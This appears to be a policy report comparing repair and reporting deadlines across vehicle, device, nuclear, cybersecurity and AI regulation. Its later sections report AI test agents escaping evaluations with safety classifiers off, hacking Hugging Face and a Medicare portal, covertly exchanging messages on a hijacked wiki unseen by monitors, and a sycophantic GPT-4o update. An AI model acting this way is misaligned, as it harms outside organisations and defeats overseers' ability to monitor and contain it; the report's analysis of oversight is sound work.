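The Cruise recall followed a single accident in San Francisco. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company stopped driverless service nationwide. Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar collision with serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver, and one event in that distance is consistent with a rate anywhere from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because it had left the dragging out of its first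 reports.

The school-bus recall shows that a recall can reach 100% completion even if the repair fails. NHTSA opened its inquiry in October 2025 after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo finished updating the fleet eight weeks after the first event in its filing, and reported the recall 23 days after finishing the update. Texas officials alleged at least 19 illegal passes (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says*, 2025). Austin's school district complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required", according to Government Technology. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

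The freeway faults followed a similar course. One Waymo car drove into a construction zone near Phoenix on 11 April 2026, five did so on 19 April and seven drove between lane-closure cones near San Francisco on 18 May, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo decided on 8 June to recall the software and reported this on 12 June, within the five working days but 62 days after the first event. It began sending the update on 16 June and returned its cars to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall entry *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

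Fourteen weeks later, Waymo cars began entering closed freeway lanes again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts 11 such incidents in Waymo's filing, from 1 October to 9 November. California's motor vehicle department barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Waymo then stopped freeway service across the country and filed another recall, but had no final fix by 20 November (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The new incidents may have a different software cause, but they put road workers in the same danger.

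Waymo contained some faults much faster than it repaired them. After a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, the company tightened its weather limits and changed its maps on every affected car the same day. It was still developing the final fix when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. For the police-signal fault, 26 weeks passed between the crash and the end of the update. A remote update shortens only the last stage of a repair, because engineers must still find the cause, change the software and test it.

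The legal deadline had little effect on the speed of the fixes in these recalls. Waymo had updated all its cars before it reported the school-bus recall, and it had replaced the software covered by the recall over gates and chains six months earlier. The report still matters because it gives NHTSA a public description of the fault to check later incidents against.

### Medical devices: deadlines to report, years to finish

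A medical-device company must tell the FDA within ten working days of starting a correction or removal that reduces a health risk. The period begins with the company's own action, so a company that does nothing has no deadline under this rule. Separate rules require companies to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. ProPublica describes one failure to report, in which Philips received thousands of complaints about breathing machines whose foam could break down into patients' lungs and did not pass them on to the FDA before its recall.

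The FDA can order a recall if a device will probably cause serious harm or death. According to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), the agency has done so only four times since Congress gave it the power in 1990, and not since 1992. Companies voluntarily started all 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, almost always after finding the problem themselves. The FDA reviews a company's plan for a voluntary recall but cannot require changes to it.

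GAO found that 62% of these recalls were still under way when it examined the data, although companies had started many of those only recently. Recalls in the most serious class took an average of 632 business days, or about two and a half years, from start to formal closure. That average covers only the 98 of 350 such recalls that the FDA had closed, so the eventual average for all 350 will probably be higher.

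The FDA causes part of the delay. Its policy is to close a recall within three months of the company reporting that it has finished, but 74% took longer, even though GAO allowed 90 business days, which is more than four calendar months. Officials said they lacked staff and gave priority to new and dangerous recalls. A hiring freeze in 2025 prevented them from filling three new posts. Officials also often skipped the companies' progress reports and in-person checks, which could have shown how many devices were repaired or returned. The time to closure is a poor measure of how long patients remained at risk, because a company may have corrected every device many months earlier.

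Some delays happen because the cause is unknown. Atalay and Yigit-Sert (2026) found in *RecallRisk-BERT* that 28.8% of 54,165 product records from FDA recalls between 2002 and 2025 listed the cause as unknown, pending, under investigation or "other". An interim measure can last for years in such cases. In 2022 the FDA warned that a silicone breathing tube might fail to ventilate patients, and two days later the manufacturer gave hospitals instructions for dealing with a blockage. The manufacturer did not tell hospitals to stop using the tubes until July 2024, after 77 complaints of problems ranging from shallow breathing to brain injury and death.

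For serious cyber vulnerabilities, FDA guidance from 2016 comes closer to a repair deadline. A company should warn customers and suggest interim protections within 30 days of learning of the flaw. Within 60 days it should fix the flaw, test the change and distribute it, so that customers can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The guidance rewards companies that meet both dates by exempting them from the ten-day report, provided they know of no resulting death or serious injury and belong to an information-sharing group. The 60 days do not include the time hospitals take to install the fix.

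### Reactors: restore it or shut down

The technical specifications in a US reactor's licence list the safety equipment that must work while the plant runs and set a deadline for restoring each item after a failure. If staff miss the deadline, the plant must shut down, even without an order from the NRC.

The standard specifications for Westinghouse-design reactors give typical deadlines. If one of two emergency diesel generators fails, staff have 72 hours to restore it, and they must check within one hour that the connections to the grid still work. If both fail, they have two hours to restore one. If they miss that deadline, they have six hours to stop the nuclear reaction and 36 hours to bring the reactor to a cold, stable state. If the specifications don't cover a combination of failures, staff must begin preparing to shut down within an hour.

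The period starts when staff discover the fault, which may be long after it began. Regular tests limit how long a fault can stay hidden. The deadline applies even if the broken generator has caused no incident, because under the specifications the loss of a protection is reason enough to act.

Shutting down also has costs and risks, since it stresses equipment and removes a source of electricity. The NRC can agree not to enforce a deadline in a particular case, for example if a shutdown would create more risk than a few extra hours of operation. It also lets many plants calculate some of their deadlines from the risk at the time. The method resembles EASA's. The plant divides an allowance, usually a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage, by the risk the failure adds per year. A failure that adds 1 in 1,000 per year gives a deadline of about 3.7 days. One that adds 1 in 10,000 per year would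 give 36 days, but the method caps deadlines at 30.

A plant must tell the NRC within four hours of starting a shutdown that its licence requires, so missed repair deadlines are visible. Staff generally need not report repairs finished on time, so there is no simple way to calculate the share of repairs that miss their deadline. In the invented case, a similar rule would name the safety classifier in advance and specify what the agent may do if the classifier stops working. The software company would then not have to decide during an incident whether the agent could run without the classifier.

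### Three days to repair an exploited flaw

CISA's 2021 directive usually gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to repair a newly listed software flaw. CISA issued its replacement, BOD 26-04, in June 2026. Agencies had to revise their policies by 7 August and must meet the new repair deadlines from 7 December, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. CISA was already applying three-day deadlines to individual flaws in September.

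The new periods depend on four yes-or-no questions, set out in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws? Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network? Can attackers automate the attack? Would it give them total control? The 16 possible combinations lead to the following periods:

- For a flaw on the list, agencies have three days if at least two of the other answers are yes, and 14 days otherwise.
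- For an unlisted flaw on a publicly reachable system, they have three days if the attack is automatable and gives total control, 14 days if only one of these is true, and 60 days if neither is.
- For an unlisted flaw on a system that outsiders cannot reach, they have 60 days if the attack is automatable. Otherwise they can wait for the next major upgrade.

Agencies can therefore repair the most dangerous flaws first and put off the low-risk ones. Interim measures can also change the deadline. If an agency disconnects a system from the internet, the system no longer counts as publicly accessible, and the repair may become less urgent.

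For the most dangerous listed flaws, agencies must also check whether attackers have already broken in. Under CISA's guidance, summarised in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, they should identify affected systems within two hours of the listing, then save the contents of memory before installing the patch. Restarting a computer erases its memory, and losing that evidence could leave an intruder undetected in a patched system. A triage report is due after 48 to 72 hours.

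Attackers can still be faster than a three-day deadline. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released a patch for two critical flaws. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks before the announcement, tens of thousands within 45 minutes of it and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to its chief executive (ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*). CISA urged immediate patching on the day of the release but listed the flaws only on 26 October, with a deadline of 29 October (MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*), so an agency could comply by patching eight days after the release. CISA advised organisations that could not patch at once to take the affected systems offline.

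Meeting a repair deadline also depends on a fix being available. On 13 October CISA gave agencies three days to fix a flaw in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product for remote access to office networks. Attackers had combined it with other flaws, one of which had no patch yet, to break into a fully patched device (SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list*). CISA listed two more flaws from the same attacks on 30 October, after Ivanti had fixed them. Agencies had until 2 November to fix one and 13 November to fix the other, according to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026).

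Most organisations take much longer. Verizon's annual report on data breaches found that more than 13,000 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days, according to CyberScoop. The data come from more than a billion repair records over four years, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied the data and sells software for managing such repairs.

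Few of those organisations had to obey CISA, so the figures do not measure how well federal agencies comply. Bitsight, a security-ratings company, found in 2024 that agencies were roughly 60% more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's dates. This suggests that a binding deadline helps, although agencies may differ in other ways, such as having more security staff. CISA cannot fine an agency for missing a date, but FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any cloud service that is not following its corresponding rules after 7 March 2027.

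The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets reporting deadlines for makers of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. For other severe security incidents, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice. The maker must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

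None of these periods limits how long a maker can take to develop a fix. From December 2027 the Act will require makers to repair vulnerabilities "without delay", in proportion to the risk, but it sets no number of days. The 14 days for the final report start only once there is a fix, so they never start if the maker doesn't produce one. The authorities will still know about the problem from the maker's early warning and can press it to act.

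### CrowdStrike: a fast update that crashed 8.5 million computers

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers around the world a faulty update that did more damage than most attacks. The update was for Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows to detect intruders, and it was one of the small files the company frequently sends to describe new methods of attack. The file used 21 input fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside its limits and crashed Windows.

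CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Many could not stay on long enough to download a corrected version, so technicians had to start them by hand in recovery mode and delete the file. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July, six days after the update. A remote update can reach a whole fleet within minutes, but it may also cut off the connection the company would need to reverse it.

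CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because they did not require a specific value in the 21st field, and a fault in its checking tool let the file through. The company released new versions of the main program in stages, but it sent these detection files to everyone at once so that customers could recognise new attacks quickly. It now releases these files in stages too and lets customers choose when to receive them. No regulator had set a deadline for the update, so the case is not evidence that legal deadlines cause accidents, but it does show what can go wrong if a developer skips a trial on part of the fleet to meet a short deadline.

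Releasing the new detection file to 1% of the computers for an hour first would probably have limited the damage to about 85,000 machines, but it would have left the other 99% without the file for that hour. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm the old version does in the meantime.

In the invented case, suppose the agent keeps its deletion permission and causes one wrongful deletion every three weeks, or about 0.05 a day. Its replacement has a 1% chance of a new fault that would delete records at every firm on the first day. Testing the replacement at four firms for a day would allow an expected 0.05 deletions by the old agent but avoid about four at the other 396 firms (1% of 396). The trial is clearly worth the delay. Attackers made hundreds of thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws within two hours, so a day's trial on a few servers could have done far more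 harm than it prevented unless the other servers were taken offline until it ended.

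## What AI laws and bills require after a serious incident

Most fixed deadlines in AI law are for companies to report incidents, as in the rules for cars and medical devices. In the EU's AI Act and the main US state laws, only one provision sets a maximum number of days for correcting an AI system or taking it out of use, and those days start only after an authority has found that the system breaks the Act. The table shows the rules as of December 2026, along with three proposals for a US federal law.

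| Rule | Status | Time to report | Time to repair or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Formally applies, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | 15, 10 or 2 days | "Without delay" |
| EU, Article 20 (high-risk systems) | From December 2027 and August 2028 | "Immediately", if the system presents a risk | "Immediately" |
| EU, Article 79 (any AI system that presents a risk) | Applies | None | Set by the national authority, at most 15 working days |
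| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice (most capable models) | Applies | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for companies that signed the code | No number |
| EU, Article 93 (general-purpose models) | Applies | None | Set by the Commission, no maximum |
| California, SB 53 | Applies | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | None |
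| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | 72 hours | None, but the government could suspend a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | 15 days | Shutdown on a government order |
| Anthropic's AEGIS Act | Private draft | 72 hours for outside evaluators | None, but a court could halt a model |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI for sensitive purposes, such as ranking job applicants, and AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. When one of these systems causes a serious incident, its provider must report it to the authority of the member state where the incident happened. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it finds a likely link between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident.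 The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach that affects people in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, all "without delay". Article 73 sets no number of days for this work, but the provider must inform the authorities before taking any investigative step that would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who retrained a faulty model to see whether the error disappeared, and kept no copy of the original, could break this rule. The rule probably does not delay removing an agent's permission to delete records, because that is an interim measure and not part of an investigation.

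Article 20 requires a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act to "immediately" correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, whether or not an incident has occurred. The article sets no deadline in days, so an authority that considers a provider too slow has to make that case afterwards. A provider that took five weeks can argue that it needed four of them to find the cause.

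The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. Under the EU's general product rules, these can include a withdrawal or recall if the risk is serious. The authority can also evaluate the system under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 79* page. If it finds that the system breaks the Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. The company must do this for every affected system it has supplied in the EU. If it doesn't, the authority can ban or recall the system in its own country, and the measure counts as justified unless the Commission or another member state objects within three months.

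The evaluation has no time limit, so the 15 working days can start long after the incident. Suppose a provider learns of an injury on 1 March and reports it on 16 March. The authority judges that the risk does not call for an immediate recall, finishes its evaluation on 1 June and orders a repair that day. The deadline is about 22 June, 16 weeks after the provider learned of the injury. The 15-working-day limit does not apply if a high-risk system meets every requirement but is still dangerous. In that case, Article 82 lets the authority set the deadline, with no maximum.

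*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed much of this. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, attributes the delay to a shortage of technical standards and of bodies to certify systems. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*), which contain Article 20 and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Article 73 is in a later chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It probably has little effect yet, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that identify those systems do not apply yet. Article 79 covers any AI system that presents a risk, so authorities can already use it, for instance against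 a practice that the Act bans.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date and took comments on a draft until 7 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents*. The draft does not cover the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers have separate reporting duties. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

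These rules would probably not cover the agent that deleted the wholesaler's records, even after 2027, because merging customer records is not on the list of high-risk uses. They would cover the same agent if the software company sold it to rank job applicants. The wholesaler may still have to report the loss under EU data-protection law, which treats the accidental loss of personal data as a breach and normally allows 72 hours to notify the regulator.

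### The most capable models in the EU

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and are built into other companies' products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, part of the Commission, "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

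The Code of Practice, which providers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets specific time limits for "undue delay". Signatories promise a first report within two days if their model was involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within 10 days if someone died. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the other two limits as five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signatories then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, but no deadline applies to resolving it.

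Providers can combine similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If a model caused serious losses at ten firms in a fortnight, its developer could therefore send a single report, but the deadline would run from the first loss.

On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked the Commission what it could do about several incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that "in extreme cases and where necessary" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which quotes him from the news agency AFP, notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents before.

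Four days earlier Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, had told MLex (2026) that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market and could at most impose fines. The Act supports Regnier on restrictions, since the European Commission's *Article 93* page lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the measures that the Commission may request from a provider. Scannell has a point about enforcement, because the Commission depends on the provider to comply, and the penalty for refusing is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. He also doubts that a restriction would matter if the model remained available on the internet, as models with published weights usually do.

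Article 93 sets no maximum period for carrying out a measure. A national authority can therefore give a small company at most 15 working days to correct a hiring tool that breaks the Act, while the Act sets no time limit for correcting the model underneath it. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Commission took its first formal step on 29 August 2026, when it requested information. According to Mondaq, such a request must set a deadline for the answer. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

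The Digital Omnibus strengthened the AI Office's powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot run by the model's developer. The Office can now impose payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year, this is up to €2.7 million a day. Unlike a single fine, daily payments add a cost for each further day of delay after the company has missed the deadline.

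### US state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". California allows 15 days from discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. New York allows 72 hours, and its law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

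Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three laws define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm: stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer.

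Near misses therefore usually go unreported. If an agent in a hospital changed the dose on an infusion pump and a nurse noticed before the patient received it, the event would fit no reporting category, though it would count as a precursor in the sense used in nuclear safety. The wholesaler's deleted records would not qualify either. When an incident qualifies, the developer has to send little more than the date and a brief summary.

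None of these laws requires a repair within a set time. SB 53 could enforce a deadline indirectly, because it makes large developers publish a safety framework that includes how they respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. A developer that promised to withdraw a dangerous component within 48 hours would then be bound by that deadline. But the company decides what to promise, and the penalty gives it a reason to avoid specific deadlines.

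### Three federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier draft. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model would count as critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, including one that a company uses only internally, if the Secretary found an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill sets the threshold for catastrophe at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with penalties of up to $10 million for each day of violation.

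The bill would give the government little information on which to base such an order. A developer would have to report only the date of the incident, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and officials would have no power to demand documents. Arnold and Llerena criticise the state laws for requiring similarly little detail. They argue that authorities need investigative powers because they often will not know which details matter until after an incident.

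Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. The bill would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their most powerful models and report incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a model shut down or limited in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control. Daily penalties would be up to $2 million for lacking a kill switch and $20 million for ignoring an order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company with revenue of $70 billion a year takes in about $190 million a day, so even the larger penalty might cost it less than a shutdown.

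Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that is out of control. A company can't meet a withdrawal deadline without that ability, so requiring it makes sense whatever the deadline. The bill leaves CISA to decide which companies, models and incidents it covers, so its scope is hard to judge.

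Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act. Under it, developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a model to be halted, and a federal judge in Washington would decide.

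Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers had disclosed by November 2026 had caused harm on that scale. The test concerns future risk, so a smaller incident could still serve as evidence, but the government would need to persuade a judge. The FAA grounded the MD-11 within four days without knowing the cause, but a Commerce Department lawyer whose only evidence was one unexplained AI incident would have trouble making a comparable case so quickly. A high threshold protects customers from losing a model they depend on because of a weak suspicion, and it also suits Anthropic, whose models the rule would cover.

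Congress could not pass all three proposals unchanged because they conflict over who could restrict a model and how. The FRONTIER Act would let only the Commerce Department restrict a model because of catastrophic risk, the AEGIS Act would require the department to go to court, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to Homeland Security. The FRONTIER and AEGIS proposals would also override state rules on incident reporting. In June 2026, the government forced a withdrawal without an AI statute when export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models.

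### Whether an incident during testing counts

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Such incidents matter for deployed products because developers often sell models that share training methods, or even weights, with the model being tested. Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws or the AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack.

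Nobody was injured, so under the state laws only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine its three conditions. First, the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This is arguable, because the agents bypassed restrictions to obtain the test's answers but may simply have used every available means without trying to hide it. Second, the behaviour must have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This is probably easier to meet, since the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Third, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is the hardest condition to meet after an attack with limited financial damage.

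A developer has to report an incident only after it concludes that all three conditions are met. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to provide the information needed to judge whether such conditions are met. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose safety and security failures. To keep the burden low, a developer could send a short notice first and a full account after dealing with the incident.

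Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the attack outside the reporting rules. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the rules do cover the attack, but warn that the Act may not cover future ones.

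The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. The Act's preamble gives this some support, because it excludes an internal model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and the use does not affect people's rights. An unreleased model that writes the code for a company's public chatbot could plausibly fail that test, but it is less clear that a model used only in evaluations would. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case decisions do not give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act will need updating if the exemption for internal models turns out to be broad.

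Even without the exemption, an incident may not be serious enough to require a report. OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to exchange about 18,000 messages. OpenAI reported this to the Commission, but in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the incident met the Act's definition of a serious one, since nobody died and no infrastructure failed. The Code of Practice requires signatories to consider near misses when they reassess their models' risks, but its reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents.

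The AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing from the incidents it covers. Some exclusion of this kind is sensible. If a developer runs 10,000 tests designed to provoke deception and the model deceives its testers in 300 of them, requiring 300 reports would give developers a reason to test less. A test run that reaches a stranger's server is different, because containment has failed and an outsider is affected. The exclusion could separate the two cases by ending once a model affects anything outside the test environment. Developers could usually apply that rule by checking network logs, without deciding whether the model had meant to deceive anyone. Under the bill as introduced, whether such a run counted as a covered incident would depend partly on the rules that CISA wrote.

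A clearer definition would not solve the problem of detection. Outside researchers found the activity on the wiki, and neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office caught it, according to TNW. No reporting period could start while the agents were posting unnoticed.

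## How long AI developers have taken to respond

Dated accounts of incidents since April 2025 suggest that the longest stage is often the time before the developer notices the incident. In tests of unreleased models, developers took between eight days and more than half a year to notice that an agent had entered someone else's systems. Where the dates are known, they began stopping the tests within hours of noticing. Most legal deadlines for reporting an AI incident start when the developer learns of it, so they do not shorten the time it takes to notice.

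The table gives four intervals for each case. The event is the first harmful act with a known date. Detection is when the developer's staff or monitoring software first picked up a problem. Containment is the first measure to stop the harm or prevent a repeat. Disclosure is the first notice to the people affected or to the public. Some intervals are ranges because only the month of an event is public.

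| Case | Setting | Event to detection | Detection to containment | Containment to final fix | Detection to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Product | 2 to 3 days | Hours | 2 days | At most 2 days |
| Grok's extremist posts, July 2025 | Product | Under 13 hours | Hours | At most 4 days | Same day |
| Grok's image tool, from December 2025 | Product | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
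| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Test | 8 days | 5.5 hours to the first stops, 4 to 10 days to a full shutdown | Unknown | 1 day to Hugging Face, 2 days to the public |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, June 2026 | Test | 44 to 55 days | Unknown | Unknown | 29 to 40 days to the government, 42 to 53 days to the public |
| Anthropic's first three reported breaches, from April 2026 | Test | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Under a day | Unknown | 4 days to those affected, 7 days to the public |
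| Anthropic's fourth reported breach, January 2026 | Test | 6 to 8 months | Tests already stopped in July | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agents on Epoch AI's website, October 2026 | Test by outside researchers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but public within 27 days of the event |

### Products in customers' hands

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, overly flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back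 first and paying users later on 29 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates the statement on OpenAI's website to late that evening. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already posted about the problem on X.

The response looks slower if the count starts at the first warning, which came before the release, when some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, so it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The rollback withdrew the faulty update but was arguably not the final fix, because on 2 May OpenAI was still working on the training and testing methods that had produced it.

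xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, contained a worse failure within a day. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X. In a public account four days later, xAI blamed an update to the code around the model, which had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Staff noticed the posts the next morning and disabled Grok's account on X at about 3 p.m., 16 hours after the update. According to xAI, the fault was in the surrounding software, so the company could remove it without retraining the model.

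The misuse of Grok's image tool lasted much longer. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. X restricted image requests in its replies to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, and on 14 January it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. It is unclear when xAI's staff first recognised the problem, but two to three weeks passed between the first wave of images and the block. Anyone on X could see the images throughout, so the delay more plausibly came from a slow decision to restrict a popular feature than from slow detection.

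Faults with no visible effects can last even longer. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with such safeguards, and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August, about four months after closing it. The gap counts as a precursor even if it harmed nobody.

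### Tests that reached other people's systems

OpenAI's agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July 2026 and were active there until 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Herbosch and Bastians note that OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office.

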